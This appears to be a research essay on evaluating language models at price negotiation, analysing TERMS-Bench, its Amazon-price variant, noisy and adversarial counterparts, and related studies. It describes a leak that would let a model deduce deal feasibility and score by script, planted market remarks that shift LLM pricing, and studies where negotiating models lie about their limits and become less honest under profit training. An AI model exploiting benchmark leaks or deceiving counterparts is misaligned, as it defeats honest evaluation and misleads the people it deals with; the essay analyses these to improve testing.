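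The counterpart's messages could also reveal its reservation value. GPT-5.2 writes these messages and receives the decision, the price, the intended tone and the conversation so far, but never the reservation value, so it has no value to disclose. When a language model plays the whole counterpart, it has to know its own limit and might reveal it, so the benchmark's designers have to search the transcripts for disclosures.

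### Episodes built from Amazon prices

A synthetic scale from 0 to 100 is easy to control but gives the model no information about the item for sale. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a variant on AmazonHistoryPrice, a dataset of 831 products in 14 categories with their historical prices. The model sees the product's name, category and description, and its average, lowest and highest past prices. The TERMS-Bench project page presents this variant as a robustness check, and the ranking of the models stays largely the same.

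In the variant, the zone typically covers 1.3% of the permitted price range, compared with 24.6% in the main test. The median zone is about as wide as before, at $28.80 compared with 24.6 points, but the permitted range now depends on the product category and has a median of $1,694. A model that ignored the product information and searched the whole range would rarely find an acceptable price, so the displayed average becomes an important guide.

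The generator also builds the reservation values around this average, which Zhang and colleagues call the reference price. In feasible episodes, it draws two non-negative amounts separately, then subtracts one from the reference price to get the seller's minimum and adds the other to get the buyer's maximum. In no-deal episodes, it draws a gap and sets the buyer's maximum half the gap below the reference price and the seller's minimum half the gap above it.

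Consider headphones with an average price of $100:

| Episode | Seller's minimum | Displayed average | Buyer's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | $90 | $100 | $115 |
| No-deal | $106 | $100 | $94 |

In the feasible episode, the generator subtracts $10 for the seller and adds $15 for the buyer. In the no-deal episode, it draws a gap of $12. A model playing the buyer is given its own maximum and the average. If its maximum is $115, which is above the average, a deal must be possible, and if it is $94, which is below, none can be. The reverse holds for a seller, so a minimum above the average means there is no deal. The model can therefore tell the two cases apart without any offer or message from the other side.

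This is a deduction from the published formulas, and Zhang and colleagues do not report it. It holds if the released episodes follow those formulas and the displayed average is the reference price that the generator used. Anyone could check both conditions in the public code repository that Zhang and colleagues name.

An agent can deduce two more facts from the formulas. In a no-deal episode, the two limits are equally far from the displayed average, so if the average is $100, a buyer with a maximum of $94 can calculate that the seller's minimum is $106. In a feasible episode, the buyer cannot calculate the seller's minimum, but it can deduce that the average lies inside the zone, so it never needs to offer more than $100, however high its own maximum.

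The main test also places the reservation values on either side of a centre, with the sign of the gap determining which value goes on which side. It hides the centre, so the model's own limit is only a weak clue to the sign. The Amazon-based variant displays the centre, so the model can use its own limit to determine the sign with certainty.

### How to read the zero false agreements

None of the eleven models tested on the Amazon-based variant reached a deal in a no-deal episode. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that real product information makes infeasible negotiations easier to recognise. Their explanation is plausible, since a person with $94 to spend on something that usually costs $100 would rightly expect difficulty. But some sellers in a real market would still accept $94, whereas no seller in these episodes will.

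The zero rate of false agreements can't show whether the models recognised that no deal was possible, through the leak or otherwise. The counterpart never trades beyond its own limit, so a model avoids every false agreement simply by respecting its own. In the main test, which displayed no reference price, twelve of the thirteen models also had no false agreements, and Qwen3.6-Plus had one in 600 no-deal episodes. Three simple programs that concede a fixed share of the distance to their limit each round had no false agreements either, although they cannot recognise an infeasible negotiation and never leave one.

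Zhang and colleagues contrast the zero rate with the main test, where models chose to leave in 6% to 100% of no-deal episodes. But the measures differ, since a model can have no false agreements and still fail to leave if the counterpart walks away or time runs out. In the main test, Claude Opus 4.7 left only 2.6% of all its negotiations, although a third were infeasible, while the counterpart walked away from 31.9%.

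Finding out whether product information helped would require comparing how often and how early each model left the no-deal episodes in the two versions. Earlier exits in the Amazon-based variant would show that something in the prompt had helped, but the cause could be either the leak or ordinary caution about an expensive product.

### Testing for leaks

The easiest check is to read exactly what the model receives, since descriptions of this can conflict even in a well-documented benchmark. According to the TERMS-Bench project page, the model gets a sentiment and a stance cue along with each price, but according to the paper, those labels are hidden and the model sees only a message written to match them. A label would be much easier to read than a message. The logged prompts would show which description is right.

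A simple classifier can then look for patterns that a reader might miss. It should use all the information the model has before the first offer, such as its role, its own limit, the price bounds and the product information, to predict whether a deal is possible. Since two thirds of TERMS-Bench episodes are feasible, a classifier that always answers "yes" is right 67% of the time. If a classifier does clearly better than that on episodes it has not seen, there is a leak. According to the published formulas, comparing the model's limit with the displayed average would be enough to reach 100% on the Amazon-based variant.

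For buyers, a limit below the average means no deal, while for sellers it means a deal. A basic linear classifier trained on both roles together could miss this pattern because the two relationships cancel out, so training one for each role is safer. Twins should also stay together when episodes are split into training and test sets. Even then, a classifier that finds nothing does not rule out a leak of a kind it cannot detect.

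The same approach works after the first offer, when the classifier predicts the counterpart's reservation value. It should do better than chance, because the offer is legitimate evidence. Its predictions should be compared with the exact probabilities that Zhang and colleagues can calculate from the program's rules, provided that the calculation also uses the model's own limit. A predictor that reliably does better than those probabilities must be getting information from elsewhere, such as the wording of the messages.

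A different kind of test measures how well an agent can do while ignoring its counterpart. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"* applied this idea to another negotiation benchmark by adding a baseline with no communication. In many scenarios, a single agent did about as well as several agents negotiating. A good score on those scenarios is therefore weak evidence of negotiating skill.

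For the Amazon-based variant, such an agent needs only two rules. If its limit rules out a deal at the displayed average, it leaves at the first opportunity. Otherwise, it offers the displayed average every round until the counterpart accepts. In the feasible headphone sale, a buyer using these rules would get $15 of the $25 zone (a share of 0.6), and a seller would get $10 (0.4). The two shares always add up to 1, so an agent that plays both roles equally often would average about 0.5 if every sale closed.

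Nearly every sale should close. Under the default settings, a neutral counterpart with moderate urgency would accept such an offer with at least 30% probability in the first round and over 60% in the last, so a deal within ten rounds is more than 99% likely. Aggressive counterparts are less likely to accept when the other side refuses to concede, so the true average would be slightly below 0.5.

On this variant, Kimi K2.6 had a surplus share of 0.498 and Qwen3.6-Plus had 0.492. A script that ignores the counterpart's prices and messages would roughly match both, so a score near 0.5 on this variant is not evidence of bargaining skill. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.710, which the script could not, so the leak doesn't explain the best results.

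Automatic prompt optimisation could uncover leaks that nobody had thought to test for. Zhang and colleagues used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better, on the main test. The resulting prompt included advice to open further from one's own limit when that limit is extreme. This may just be sensible bargaining, but a program starting to exploit a link between the model's limit and the width of the zone would also produce such advice. If the same procedure produced a rule about limits and average prices on the Amazon-based variant, it would reveal a leak in that variant.

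Designers could fix this by shifting both reservation values by the same random amount, so that the displayed average is no longer the dividing line between them. With large enough shifts, a buyer's maximum of $94 could belong to a no-deal episode centred on $100 or to a feasible one centred on $80. The average would still be useful information about the product, as in a real market. Designers could then rerun the classifier to check that its advantage had mostly disappeared, and rerun the models to see how much their scores and exit rates had depended on it.

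## What do noisy or corrupted prices test?

A little noise in the counterpart's prices keeps its reservation value hidden. A lot of noise creates a stress condition, which is a counterpart family designed to make bargaining harder. This should show whether a model still bargains sensibly with poor evidence, though what counts as sensible depends on where the error is introduced.

### Four kinds of unreliable price

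Take the buyer from the opening example, with a maximum of 60.

The seller's real offers may vary at random. For example, it might ask 54 when it would normally ask 58. The offer is binding, so the buyer can buy the item at 54. A good buyer accepts if that is better than what further bargaining would probably bring. If it keeps bargaining, it infers little from one large drop, because the next may be tiny.

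The buyer may also see a wrong price. For example, a buyer's maximum is 60 and the seller asks 62, but a faulty data feed displays 58. If accepting commits the buyer to the true price, it pays 2 more than its maximum. With display errors that have a standard deviation of 4 points, a true price of 62 would appear as less than 60 about 31% of the time, so a buyer who accepts anything that looks affordable will often lose money. A careful buyer asks the seller to confirm the price, or offers 58 itself so that the deal can only close at 58.

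A public reference price can also be false even when every offer is accurate. Suppose a buyer is willing to pay at most 60, and a website lists the usual price as 80 when it is really 50. The buyer's maximum is still 60, unless the buyer plans to resell the item. The reference price is only evidence about what the seller might accept, and the buyer should give it less weight as real offers come in.

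Finally, someone may plant information to mislead the buyer, such as a comment that supplies are running out. Planted errors all point the same way, so they don't cancel out over many observations as honest errors tend to, and reading more of them makes the buyer more wrong. A good agent considers who supplied the information and what they stand to gain. If someone has changed only the format of a price, writing "5,400 cents" for 54, the agent's decision should not change.

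TERMS-Bench tests only random offers. Its Amazon-based variant displays a reference price but does not falsify it. A false reference price would be easy to add and would also expose models that exploit the leak in that variant. If the benchmark raised the displayed average for the headphones from $100 to $130, a buyer with a maximum of $115 should still find out what the seller will accept, but a model that only compares its limit with the average would leave the negotiation.

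Sometimes the price is clear but the value of the deal is uncertain. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models negotiate supply contracts in simulated environments with different amounts of randomness. Without randomness, the contracts were fairly efficient. In one highly random environment, only 3 of 9 model pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides on average, with three contracts per pairing. Those models had to judge risk, which noisy offers do not require. In TERMS-Bench, for example, a buyer who can pay at most 60 always knows that a deal at 54 is worth 6.

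### The Stochastic family

Zhang and colleagues call their noisy counterpart family Stochastic. Before each counter-offer, the program adds a random amount to its planned concession, with a standard deviation of 8 points on a price scale from 0 to 100. The standard deviation is 1 or 3 points in the other five families. The researchers call the resulting prices "corrupted", but the model always receives the true offer and can accept it.

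Messages in the Stochastic family are also less informative. According to the published settings, a conciliatory counterpart's tone is positive 60% of the time and an aggressive counterpart's 23% of the time, compared with 75% and 2% in the families with informative messages. A conciliatory counterpart is therefore less than 3 times as likely as an aggressive one to send a friendly message, compared with about 33 times as likely in the other families.

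The table averages surplus shares over the two types of feasible scenario. The fourth column covers the ten language models whose scores the paper breaks down by family. The last column covers the slowest of the three fixed-concession programs, which gives up 1% each round.

| Counterpart family | Price noise (points) | Messages | Ten models | 1% script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 1 | informative | 0.54 | 0.23 |
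| Taciturn | 1 | muted | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Expressive | 3 | informative | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Strategic | 3 | muted | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Stochastic | 8 | weakly informative | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Adversarial | 1 | pressuring | 0.50 | 0.21 |

The models did as well against the Stochastic family, the noisiest, as against any other. Claude Opus 4.7 had its best scores against it in both types of feasible scenario (0.694 and 0.718), and so did GPT-5.4 (0.596 and 0.613). GPT-4o-mini was an exception, scoring 0.14 against this family and 0.19 overall. Each model's score in each scenario type has a margin of error of about 0.05, so small differences between families mean little.

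Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are hurt by their sensitivity to cues, not by environmental noise. The scores are compatible with that, but they don't show that the models handle noise well, because the Stochastic family differs from the others in its messages and in how strongly it reacts to the model's concessions, as well as in its price noise. Informative messages lowered scores elsewhere, so less informative ones may have raised them here. The noise itself may also have made the counterpart easier to exploit.

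### Why noise can help the tested model

The seller program repeats its old price whenever noise would have raised it. If noise lowers the price, the lower price stands, and the program starts its next concession from there. The buyer therefore benefits from noise that lowers the price and avoids most of the harm from noise that raises it.

To see how much this is worth, take a seller whose price is *d* points above its minimum and which concedes at the default rate of 26%. With noise of standard deviation σ and a standard normal draw *Z*, its actual concession is

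$$C=\min\{d,\;\max(0,\;0.26\,d+\sigma Z)\}.$$

The inner maximum stops the price from rising, and the outer minimum stops it at the seller's limit. Averaging over *Z* gives the expected concession:

| Distance above minimum | No noise | 1 point | 3 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 8.5 |

At a distance of 10, the planned drop is 2.6. With 8 points of noise, the price would rise in 37% of draws, but the program holds it steady. In another 18%, the price would fall below the minimum, but the program stops it there. The first limit blocks more of the noise than the second, so the average concession rises by half, to 3.9. Even a seller that planned no concession would lower its price by 2.8 points on average. At a distance of 30, the effect is much smaller because noise seldom reverses the larger planned drop. Similarly, a buyer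 program, which may never lower its offer, raises it by more than planned on average.

This is arithmetic from the published rules, not a finding of Zhang and colleagues, but the 1% script's results offer some support for it. The script ignores messages and barely concedes, so the families' different reactions to concessions hardly affect it. It also closes almost all its deals by accepting the counterpart's price, so it should benefit fully from extra price drops. Its average share was 0.26 against the two non-adversarial families with 1 point of noise, 0.28 against the two with 3 points, and 0.34 against the Stochastic family.

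But the Candid and Taciturn families use the same pricing rules, and the script still scored 0.23 against one and 0.29 against the other. That gap must come from the random draws, and it is as large as the Stochastic family's lead over Taciturn.

The language models should benefit less directly. In about 80% of Claude Opus 4.7's deals, the program accepted the model's offer, and the program ignores its own last price when deciding whether to accept.

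An ablation, which reruns a test with one component changed, could settle the question. It would keep the Stochastic family's messages, reactions, hidden values and random draws the same, and change only the noise, from 8 points to 3, 1 and 0. Another version would remove the bias by drawing each concession uniformly between 0 and 52% of the remaining distance, which would keep the average at 26% and never let the price rise or pass the limit. If the models did worse against this version than against the original, the one-sided noise had probably been helping them.

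The ban on raising a price is a design choice. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) reports that a language model acting as a freight broker went back on its earlier offers 2.64 times per negotiation when its prompt did not forbid this. If a counterpart were allowed to do the same, noise could raise its price as well as lower it. A patient buyer would still have an advantage, because it could wait for a random dip and accept at once.

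### Planted and reformatted market information

The closest evidence on planted information comes from price-setting, not bargaining. *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) simulated markets in which two or three competing firms each used an agent to set its price every round. It altered what one firm's agent read about the market, without changing the market itself or telling the agent what to do. It rewrote numbers ("147 cents" for 1.47), listed the firms in a different order, or added a remark such as "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand."

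The remarks had the largest effects. The study measures profit on an index where 0 is the normal competitive level and 1 is the level that maximises the firms' joint profit. With GPT-4o, the remark about stagnation lowered the index from 0.61 to −1.88. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also earned less, as did the four smallest of the nine open-weight models. The effects of format and order varied in size and direction, and larger models were not consistently more robust.

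Each condition had only five runs, except one that had a single run, so the smaller effects are uncertain. The baseline for Llama-8B, with no altered information, averaged −1.19 in the main experiment and +0.79 in a separate set of control runs. This difference of about 2 is larger than the average effects of reformatting (1.3) and reordering (1.0) on the same model. The remark about stagnation lowered the index by 2.8 in the first set and 3.9 in the second, so that result is much more reliable.

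Lee and Park checked whether any added sentence would have a similar effect. None of nine comparisons with neutral sentences was statistically significant, although pooling them showed a smaller drop for Llama-8B. They also ran a rule-based pricing program with random noise of 2 or 5 cents in its prices, which left the index within 0.04 of zero. In that market, this noise did almost no harm to a program that priced well. Because the program cannot read remarks, its immunity to them does not show how well a careful reader would do.

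In these markets, demand is fixed and the remarks contain no useful information. In a negotiation, however, news of weak demand could be real evidence that a seller is in a hurry, and ignoring it would be a mistake. A bargaining benchmark could make the remarks uninformative by choosing each one at random and telling the model so, then run the same episodes with a neutral sentence as a control. Any consistent difference in the model's prices between the two versions would then be an error.

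Another option is to delete remarks before the agent sees them. This brought GPT-4o's index back up to 0.08, but in a real market it would also throw away true information.

### Choosing a noise level

TERMS-Bench sets its noise as a percentage of the price range, but the effect of the noise depends more on the size of the concessions and the width of the zone. When a neutral seller with medium urgency is within 31 points of its minimum, eight points of noise is larger than its planned concession. Those 31 points cover most of a typical zone in the main test.

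The same percentage has a much stronger effect in the Amazon-based variant. If the variant keeps the published settings, noise of 8% is about six times as wide as its typical zone (1.3% of the range). A seller whose price had just reached the buyer's maximum would then have a 45% chance of falling to its own minimum at its next counter-offer. Even the 1% noise used for the quietest families spans most of a typical zone. Scaling the noise to the zone or to the planned concession would avoid this.

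Designers should also measure how the noise changes the best achievable score. The reference policy takes the noise level as an input, so they can recompute this score for each level. The score could rise or fall, because one-sided noise brings prices down faster, which raises it, but also makes each price less informative about the seller's limit, which lowers it. Noise can even reveal the limit sooner, by pushing the price down to the minimum.

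In a hypothetical example, extra noise raises the reference policy's surplus share from 0.90 to 0.94 and a model's from 0.65 to 0.66. The model's raw score has improved, but it has fallen from 72% to 70% of the reference policy's score. Reporting only the raw score would make the model look more robust to noise than it is.

The reference policy is given the counterpart's noise level, while the tested model has to infer it. Giving the model the noise level in a second set of runs would show how much of its shortfall comes from lacking that information.

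Running simple scripts is an easy first check on what the noise does. If a script that ignores the counterpart's messages and hardly concedes does better as the noise increases, the noise has made the test easier in at least one respect. Replacing a programmed counterpart with a language model is a poor way to add noise, because it also changes the counterpart's average behaviour. When *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* replaced programmed carriers with language models, the hardliners became easier to deal with, while carriers that exploited deadlines became harder.

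Detecting small effects also takes many episodes. With 100 episodes per noise level and a margin of error of 0.05 on each score, the margin on the difference between two levels is about 0.07 if the episodes are independent. Four times as many episodes would halve that margin. Reusing the same hidden values and random draws at every noise level should reduce it further without adding episodes.

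## What makes a counterpart adversarial, and what does losing to it show?

Hostile behaviour is the other way to make bargaining harder. It takes several forms, and a model may cope with one and fail at another. In these examples, the buyer will pay at most 60 and the seller's minimum is 40.

| Behaviour | Example | Sign of a mistake by the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Hard bargaining | The seller opens at 95 and comes down very slowly | Earning less than a good strategy would against the same seller |
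| Pressure in language | The seller asks 55 and threatens to end the talks | Paying more than if the same prices came with neutral messages |
| Emotional appeal | The seller asks 55 and pleads that the rent is due | Paying more out of sympathy, when the money belongs to someone else |
| Lying about private values | The seller claims that the item cost 54 | Paying more because of a claim that the buyer cannot check |
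| Sabotage | The seller has no intention of agreeing to anything | Staying when time or another seller would be worth more |

Hard bargaining and sabotage reduce what even a perfect buyer could earn, but empty threats, pleas and lies do not, because the buyer could ignore them. When the seller concedes little, a low share of the surplus is therefore weak evidence that the buyer made a mistake. It is much stronger evidence when only the seller's words have changed.

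Abdelnabi and colleagues tested greed and sabotage in 2023, in a game where several parties negotiated over a joint project and one of them could have instructions to wreck the deal. Sabotage matters less in the main TERMS-Bench test, because the model earns zero whether it leaves or stays without a deal. In an extension by Zhang and colleagues, the model runs a small business and pays an operating cost each round, so a counterpart that only stalled would cost it money.

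### The Adversarial family

The Adversarial family in TERMS-Bench combines hard bargaining with pressuring language. In the other five families, a counterpart is equally likely to be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. In this one, 80% are aggressive, 15% neutral and 5% conciliatory. The counterpart program also reacts more harshly to a model that concedes quickly and to one that holds firm. Its messages always have a negative tone and a pressuring posture, whatever its stance.

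Aggressive counterparts concede less in every family. With each counter-offer, they concede 16% of the remaining distance to their limit, compared with 26% for neutral counterparts and 36% for conciliatory ones, when urgency is moderate and the model has not recently conceded. The average is 26% when the three stances are equally common and 18.5% in the Adversarial mix, even before accounting for the harsher reactions.

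To see those reactions, compare two aggressive sellers of middling urgency, one from the Candid family and one from the Adversarial family. It is round five of ten, and the buyer has just offered 10 points more than the seller's minimum. By the published rules, the seller's response depends on how the buyer has been moving:

| Buyer's recent moves | Candid seller accepts | Adversarial seller accepts | Candid seller's next concession | Adversarial seller's next concession |
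|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 33% | 16% | 16% |
| Up 5 points a round | 49% | 31% | 11% | 3% |
| Up 10 points a round | 61% | 57% | 6% | 0% |

Before noise is added, each concession is a share of the remaining distance. A buyer that raises its offer by 5 points a round loses almost all of the concession the Adversarial seller would otherwise have made next, and its offer is no more likely to be accepted than if the buyer had not raised it.

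Zhang and colleagues describe measured movement as the best approach to aggressive counterparts. But under the default settings, the program counts any move smaller than 10 points as holding firm, so the buyer who moves by 5 is penalised twice. The seller concedes less because the buyer has moved, and is less likely to accept because the move still counts as holding firm. Ten points is about two fifths of a typical zone, so a buyer who avoids the penalty for firmness will use up most of its room in two or three rounds.

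Nine of the ten language models with published scores by family had their lowest average surplus share against the Adversarial family; the exception was GPT-4o-mini. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.60 against it, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 against the other families. Some margins were tiny. Qwen3.6-Plus, for example, averaged less than 0.01 lower against the Adversarial family than against the Candid one.

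### Did the pressure work?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the messages, arguing that pressure triggers brittle behaviour. The comparison can't establish this, because the mix of stances, the reactions to the model's offers and the messages all change at once. Even a model that ignored the messages could earn less from a seller who conceded less.

The fixed-concession scripts cannot read messages, so their scores give some idea of how much the pricing matters. The script that concedes 1% each round averaged 0.21 against the Adversarial family and 0.27 overall, and the 10% script averaged 0.25 and 0.29. The 30% script did slightly better against the Adversarial family, averaging 0.42 compared with 0.39 overall. Harder pricing therefore seems to hurt slow conceders, but these differences are only a rough guide because each family also has its own random draws.

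The ten models did not break their own limits more often under adversarial pressure, which they might have done if pressure made them give in. In no-deal episodes, they offered or accepted a price beyond their limit 1.8% of the time against the Adversarial family, compared with 1.2% to 2.4% against the other families. The Expressive family had the highest rate. The models could still have conceded too much within their limits, which this count does not detect.

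A direct test of pressure would replace the Taciturn family's neutral messages with the Adversarial family's wording and keep the hidden values, pricing rules and random draws the same. Any difference in the results would come from the tested model's reaction to the wording. As a check, the scripts should get identical scores in both versions.

Other versions would change only the mix of stances or only the reactions to the model's offers. Running all eight combinations of the three factors would also show whether the factors interact. Pressure might have no effect while a seller is conceding but work well once the price has stopped moving. A seller with hard prices and friendly messages would be particularly informative, since the Adversarial family never produces one.

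Even a clear reaction to pressure is not always a mistake. In the Candid family, pressuring messages come more often from aggressive counterparts, so a good negotiator should take them into account. As with remarks about the market, choosing the tone at random and telling the model so would remove this reason to react.

A reference score for each counterpart family is also missing. If the reference policy's surplus share fell from 0.90 against the Taciturn family to 0.75 against the Adversarial one, the harder counterpart would account for a model's whole drop from 0.60 to 0.50, because the model would earn two-thirds of the reference share against both.

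Zhang and colleagues can calculate these yardsticks. Their reference policy already starts from the 80% share of aggressive counterparts in this family, and they use family-specific gaps to break down a model's shortfall by cause. But their table of scores by family reports raw surplus shares. The reference policy is also given the counterpart's family, so part of any remaining gap comes from the model having to infer it.

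### Begging, insulting and unyielding sellers

Other researchers have tested emotional appeals and insults by changing the instructions given to a language model that plays the seller. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer by trial and error on 802 Amazon products, then tested it on 128 others. The buyer was a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and the seller was an untrained copy of the same model. The buyer's reward for a feasible purchase was its share of the surplus, and it scored −1 if it exceeded its budget or broke the required format.

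For the hostile tests, the seller received an extra paragraph of instructions. The begging seller had to act desperate and plead for a better deal at every turn. The insulting seller used threats and abuse. The unyielding seller praised its own position and refused almost every offer. The table compares the trained buyer with GPT-5.4 using high reasoning. In the last row, GPT-5.4 replaces Qwen as the seller.

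| Seller | Trained buyer: reward | Trained buyer: deals closed | GPT-5.4 buyer: reward | GPT-5.4 buyer: deals closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.402 | 91.8% |
| Begging | 0.695 | 76.6% | 0.380 | 89.3% |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 73.2% | 0.227 | 63.7% |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | 40.0% | 0.026 | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | 75.0% | 0.182 | 91.4% |

Some of these rewards conflict with the paper's definitions. The paper defines the buyer's share of the zone as an average over closed deals, so the reward cannot exceed the deal rate times that share. For the trained buyer against the begging seller, that limit is 0.766 × 0.699 = 0.54, but the reported reward is 0.695. The share in the hostile tests may also include failed negotiations, counted as zero, in which case the reward could be right.

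The trained buyer leads on either reading. The product of deal rate and share is 0.54 versus 0.37 with the begging seller, 0.37 versus 0.15 with the insulting one, and 0.05 versus almost zero with the unyielding one. Liu and colleagues report two sets of rewards for GPT-5.4 against the insulting and unyielding sellers. The table above uses the higher set, which is reported with deal rates. The other set gives 0.126 against the insulting seller and −0.001 against the unyielding one.

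The trained buyer got better prices but lost more deals. GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning all closed more sales with the begging seller, at rates from 83% to 89%. The reward doesn't penalize a missed purchase, but a company that would have to stop production without the item might reasonably prefer GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning also scored low against the neutral seller, so "artificial empathy", Liu and colleagues' explanation for the low scores against the begging seller, cannot be the main reason. GPT-5.4's drop from 0.402 to 0.380 is within the margin of error, and the trained buyer's reward fell by more, from 0.766 to 0.695. Begging may have slightly affected Kimi-K2-Thinking (0.342 to 0.290) and DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning (0.324 to 0.283).

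The smaller drops cannot be attributed to sympathy alone either, because the seller was a language model, and telling it to beg for a better deal may change the prices it accepts as well as its tone. A hybrid counterpart like the one in TERMS-Bench would avoid this problem.

Budget violations are easier to interpret, because offering more than the budget is a mistake however tough the seller is. Llama-3.3-70B went over budget in 15.6% of negotiations with the neutral seller, 36.9% with the insulting one and 52.0% with the unyielding one. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning never did. Hostile sellers can evidently push some weaker models over budget, though repeated refusals may do this as effectively as harsh language.

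Against the unyielding seller, GPT-5.4 closed only 6.6% of sales, while the trained buyer closed 40%, so many of the deals GPT-5.4 missed were possible. When nobody can compute a reference policy, one model's score can help to interpret another's by giving a lower bound on what a good buyer could achieve.

### Does the training carry over to other sellers?

The three hostile sellers were the same model the buyer had trained against, with new instructions. GPT-5.4 was a stronger test as seller because it took no part in the training. Against it, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.408, still more than twice GPT-5.4's result as a buyer against the same seller.

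The comparison with the untrained buyer is even more encouraging. Training raised the reward against the familiar seller by 0.75, from 0.013 to 0.766. Against GPT-5.4, the trained buyer was ahead by 0.68, because the untrained one scored −0.274 and exceeded its budget in almost a third of negotiations. Even if the trained buyer's true reward against GPT-5.4 was only 0.31, as the deal rate and share would imply, most of the improvement carried over.

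This is good evidence of transfer to one other language model, but the product dataset, six-turn format and instructions were the same. A harder test of the training would be negotiating against people, who might take offence at very low openings, or against a program that did not respond to arguments.

A program would also help determine what the buyer learned. Over the first 12 of 60 training steps, the buyer made lower and lower opening offers. Sellers then began to walk away, and the buyer raised its opening offers until the deal rate recovered. After step 30, it opened lower again but still closed about 90% of feasible sales. Liu and colleagues credit this last stage to better persuasion, but better-timed concessions could have had the same effect.

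Their main example shows how hard the two are to separate. The buyer had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that had cost the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, then announced its maximum and paid the full $56. The trained buyer opened at $10, and the seller replied that it could not go below $30. The buyer then offered $25 and finally $30, which it said was the most it could pay, and the seller accepted.

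The buyer's last message may have helped, but the seller had already named $30. Repeating the test with only numerical offers would show how much the words contributed. The last message was also a lie, since the buyer could have paid $26 more.

### Lies about private values

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studied such lies directly. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each bargained with a copy of themselves over ten cheap household goods, such as rice, soap and canned tuna. Each round worked like Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-price game, with a message added to each price.

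Each side was told its own reservation value, and the experiment varied whether it was also told the other side's. In some negotiations both sides were told, in some only the buyer or only the seller was, and in some neither was. A side that wasn't told the other's value was still given the range it came from. Each model played 80 negotiations under each condition. GPT-5.2 then used the transcripts and the true values to rate the informed side's honesty and the uninformed side's credulity from 0 to 4.

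When only one side was informed, the informed side scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. The uninformed side scored between 2.3 and 2.7 for credulity, where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them. The models were therefore fairly misleading when informed and slightly too trusting when uninformed.

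The uninformed side got the better deal, which is the opposite of what bargaining theory predicts. When only the seller knew both values, buyers kept between 58% and 70% of the available gain, depending on the model. When only the buyer knew both, sellers kept between 62% and 68%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side made ambitious opening offers and the informed side conceded towards those offers.

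The set-up also limits the damage a lie can do. For rice, the seller's minimum was always between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's maximum between $2.10 and $3.00. A buyer who knows the seller's range can be sure that $2.10 is acceptable, so a seller who claims a cost of $2.40 must be lying. Real buyers seldom have such a guarantee. The result is poor evidence that dishonesty fails in general, and it cannot show that models that don't know the seller's range are safe from lies.

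Ratings of credulity are an indirect measure because a buyer can sound trusting and still offer very little. A fixed program playing the seller could test trust through prices by claiming a cost of 45 in one run and 55 in another, while keeping the same actual minimum and pricing rules. If the buyer offered more after the higher claim, it had given the claim some weight. Comparing both runs with one in which the seller made no claim would show how much that trust cost the buyer.

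Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. Training it as a buyer lowered prices by about 45% of the available gain when it knew the seller's limit, and its honesty rating fell by 0.35. Training it as a seller raised prices by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and lowered its honesty rating by up to 0.72. With the more effective method, the average price exceeded the buyer's maximum, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

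Nothing in the reward favoured deception, so the decline in honesty came from training for profit alone. But lying may not be what earned the extra money. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one copy of the model to play both roles, the model exchanged almost the same bland pleasantries in an example transcript as before training, but its price offers had moved past the other side's limit. In that experiment, the trained pair closed fewer deals than the untrained pair, and their combined gains fell by up to 14% of the total available.

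## What makes a comparison between language models fair?

Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest surplus share in TERMS-Bench, at 0.694, and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 is second, at 0.686. These scores show that Claude bargains better only if both models were given the same test and the gap of 0.008 is not due to chance.

### The same test for every model

The table lists what a comparison has to hold equal. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

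| Condition | In TERMS-Bench | Risk if it differs between models |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | The same 1,800 for every model | One model draws wider zones or softer counterparts |
| Role | Buyer in half, seller in half | A strong seller gains by selling more often |
| Opening offer | The model opens half the time | A model that answers has already seen a price |
| Prompt | One text per role, with some bargaining advice | Better advice passes for better bargaining |
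| Visible history | The last six rounds | A longer record makes the counterpart easier to read |
| Reasoning | Highest setting available, up to 16,000 tokens per reply | Extra thinking raises the score |
| Output format | One structured object with decision, price and message | A looser format forgives more mistakes |
| Errors | A fixed replacement move | A kinder replacement hides failures |

The top two models could switch places if models didn't play buyer and seller equally often. Zhang and colleagues found that twelve of the thirteen models earned more as sellers than as buyers. The difference was 0.095 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.038 for GLM-5.1. Since each model plays both roles equally often, the scores work out at about 0.742 as a seller and 0.647 as a buyer for Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.705 and 0.667 for GLM-5.1. A test with buyers only would have put GLM-5.1 first, though by less than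 the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.7, third overall, would be second among sellers and sixth among buyers. Balancing the roles keeps the average from favoring models that are stronger in one role, but the buyers' scores are more relevant to a company that only buys.

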